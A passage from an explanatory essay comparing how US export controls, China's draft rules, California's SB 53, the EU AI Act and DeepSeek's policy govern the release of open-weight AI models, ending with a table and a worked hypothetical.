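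This approach assumes that warning signs will appear early enough for the government to act before anyone publishes a model too dangerous to tolerate. Tests of closed models can provide some warning, but no more than the time open models take to catch up.

The government has since used export controls, though on closed models. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

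The American order required a licence even to let foreigners use a model on Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese draft, the Ministry of Commerce says, letting foreigners use a model through an app or programming interface would not count as exporting its technology, but handing over the weights would. The Chinese distinction fits the risk better, because a developer can cut off someone who uses its servers but not someone who has the weights.

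American export law is also poorly suited to controlling open weights, because it generally does not apply to software that anyone can already obtain. A foreigner who needed a licence to use Fable 5 in June could download Llama without one. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on weights covered only closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May.

The chokepoints Khawam has in mind probably include the chips needed to run a large model, the companies that rent out computing, and improved versions that a developer has not yet published. Controlling these could hinder a group that wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone from running a small model on a laptop.

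### The argument over Chinese models

The American debate in 2026 was largely about Chinese models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security. It counted at least seven Chinese developers that release the weights of highly capable systems.

In July, the White House reportedly favoured a ban on particular Chinese models. Such a ban would depend more on who made a model than on what it can do. It might reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the weights. It would also take the models away from law-abiding American defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to help investigate its break-in.

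Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for both open and closed models, which would mean judging a model by its abilities, wherever it came from. But the American government can't make a Chinese company submit a model for testing before publishing it in China. It can test the model after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then the result can't stop people from getting the weights.

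California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether open or closed. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risks when they release a model. These include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law does not count the risk from information that people could already find publicly from a source other than an AI model. It mainly requires disclosure, and no official has to approve a release.

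### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. This exemption covers most open models, but not those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

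The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, though this has little point once the weights are public. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and China's draft. The largest Chinese models that ChinaTalk describes used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the other two.

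Developers have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. The Act's preamble gives open release as a reason to notify early, because it may be harder to make a developer comply after publication. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Such an order could end all legitimate access to a closed model, but its main effect on an open model would be to stop official downloads. The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was eventually taken down after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse images, but Transformer reports that copies still circulate.

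A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Its four main categories of risk are almost the same as DeepSeek's, which suggests that the company borrowed from it. The code lets a developer do less testing if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been fully assessed and found acceptable. DeepSeek's L1 doesn't require such an assessment, so the stronger open model that justifies publication could be one that nobody has assessed.

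### The same release under different rules

The rules for publishing weights differ in who decides, whether they compare a model with fixed limits or with existing models, and how they separate cyber risks from biological ones.

| Rule | Who decides on publication | Fixed limits or existing models? | Are cyber and biology separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek | Existing models set the level; fixed red lines also apply at L2 and L3 | Yes, and one area can block publication |
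| China's draft | The developer, with a near-automatic licence, unless the ban applies | Fixed sizes, or a place in the world's top ten | Cyber tools have their own entries; pathogen technology comes under biomedicine |
| American federal advice of 2024 | The developer, while the government monitors | Mainly existing models and tools | Yes, in the assessment of risks |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must disclose its assessment | Fixed levels of harm, not counting information public elsewhere | Yes, in the definition of catastrophic risk |
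| EU AI Act and code | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | A fixed computing threshold, then a judgement of whether the risk is acceptable | Yes, in the code |

Suppose a developer trains an open model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and one trillion parameters. It is slightly weaker than the best open model at cyber attacks but matches the best closed models in biology. DeepSeek's policy would allow publication on cyber grounds but forbid it on biological grounds unless the developer could show a margin of safety. The EU's rules would require the developer to assess both risks. California's law would not apply, and the Chinese draft would require a licence for the weights only if the model ranked in the top ten on some measure. DeepSeek's policy could therefore block a model that is too small to fall under California's law or to need a licence under the Chinese draft.

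None of these rules directly allows a developer to publish a model's weights by proving that the model helps defenders more than attackers. The American advice of 2024 does weigh benefits against risks, and a European developer could cite better defences when arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepSeek's conditions concern only risk. Considering only risk is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, where the same ability can both cause and prevent harm.
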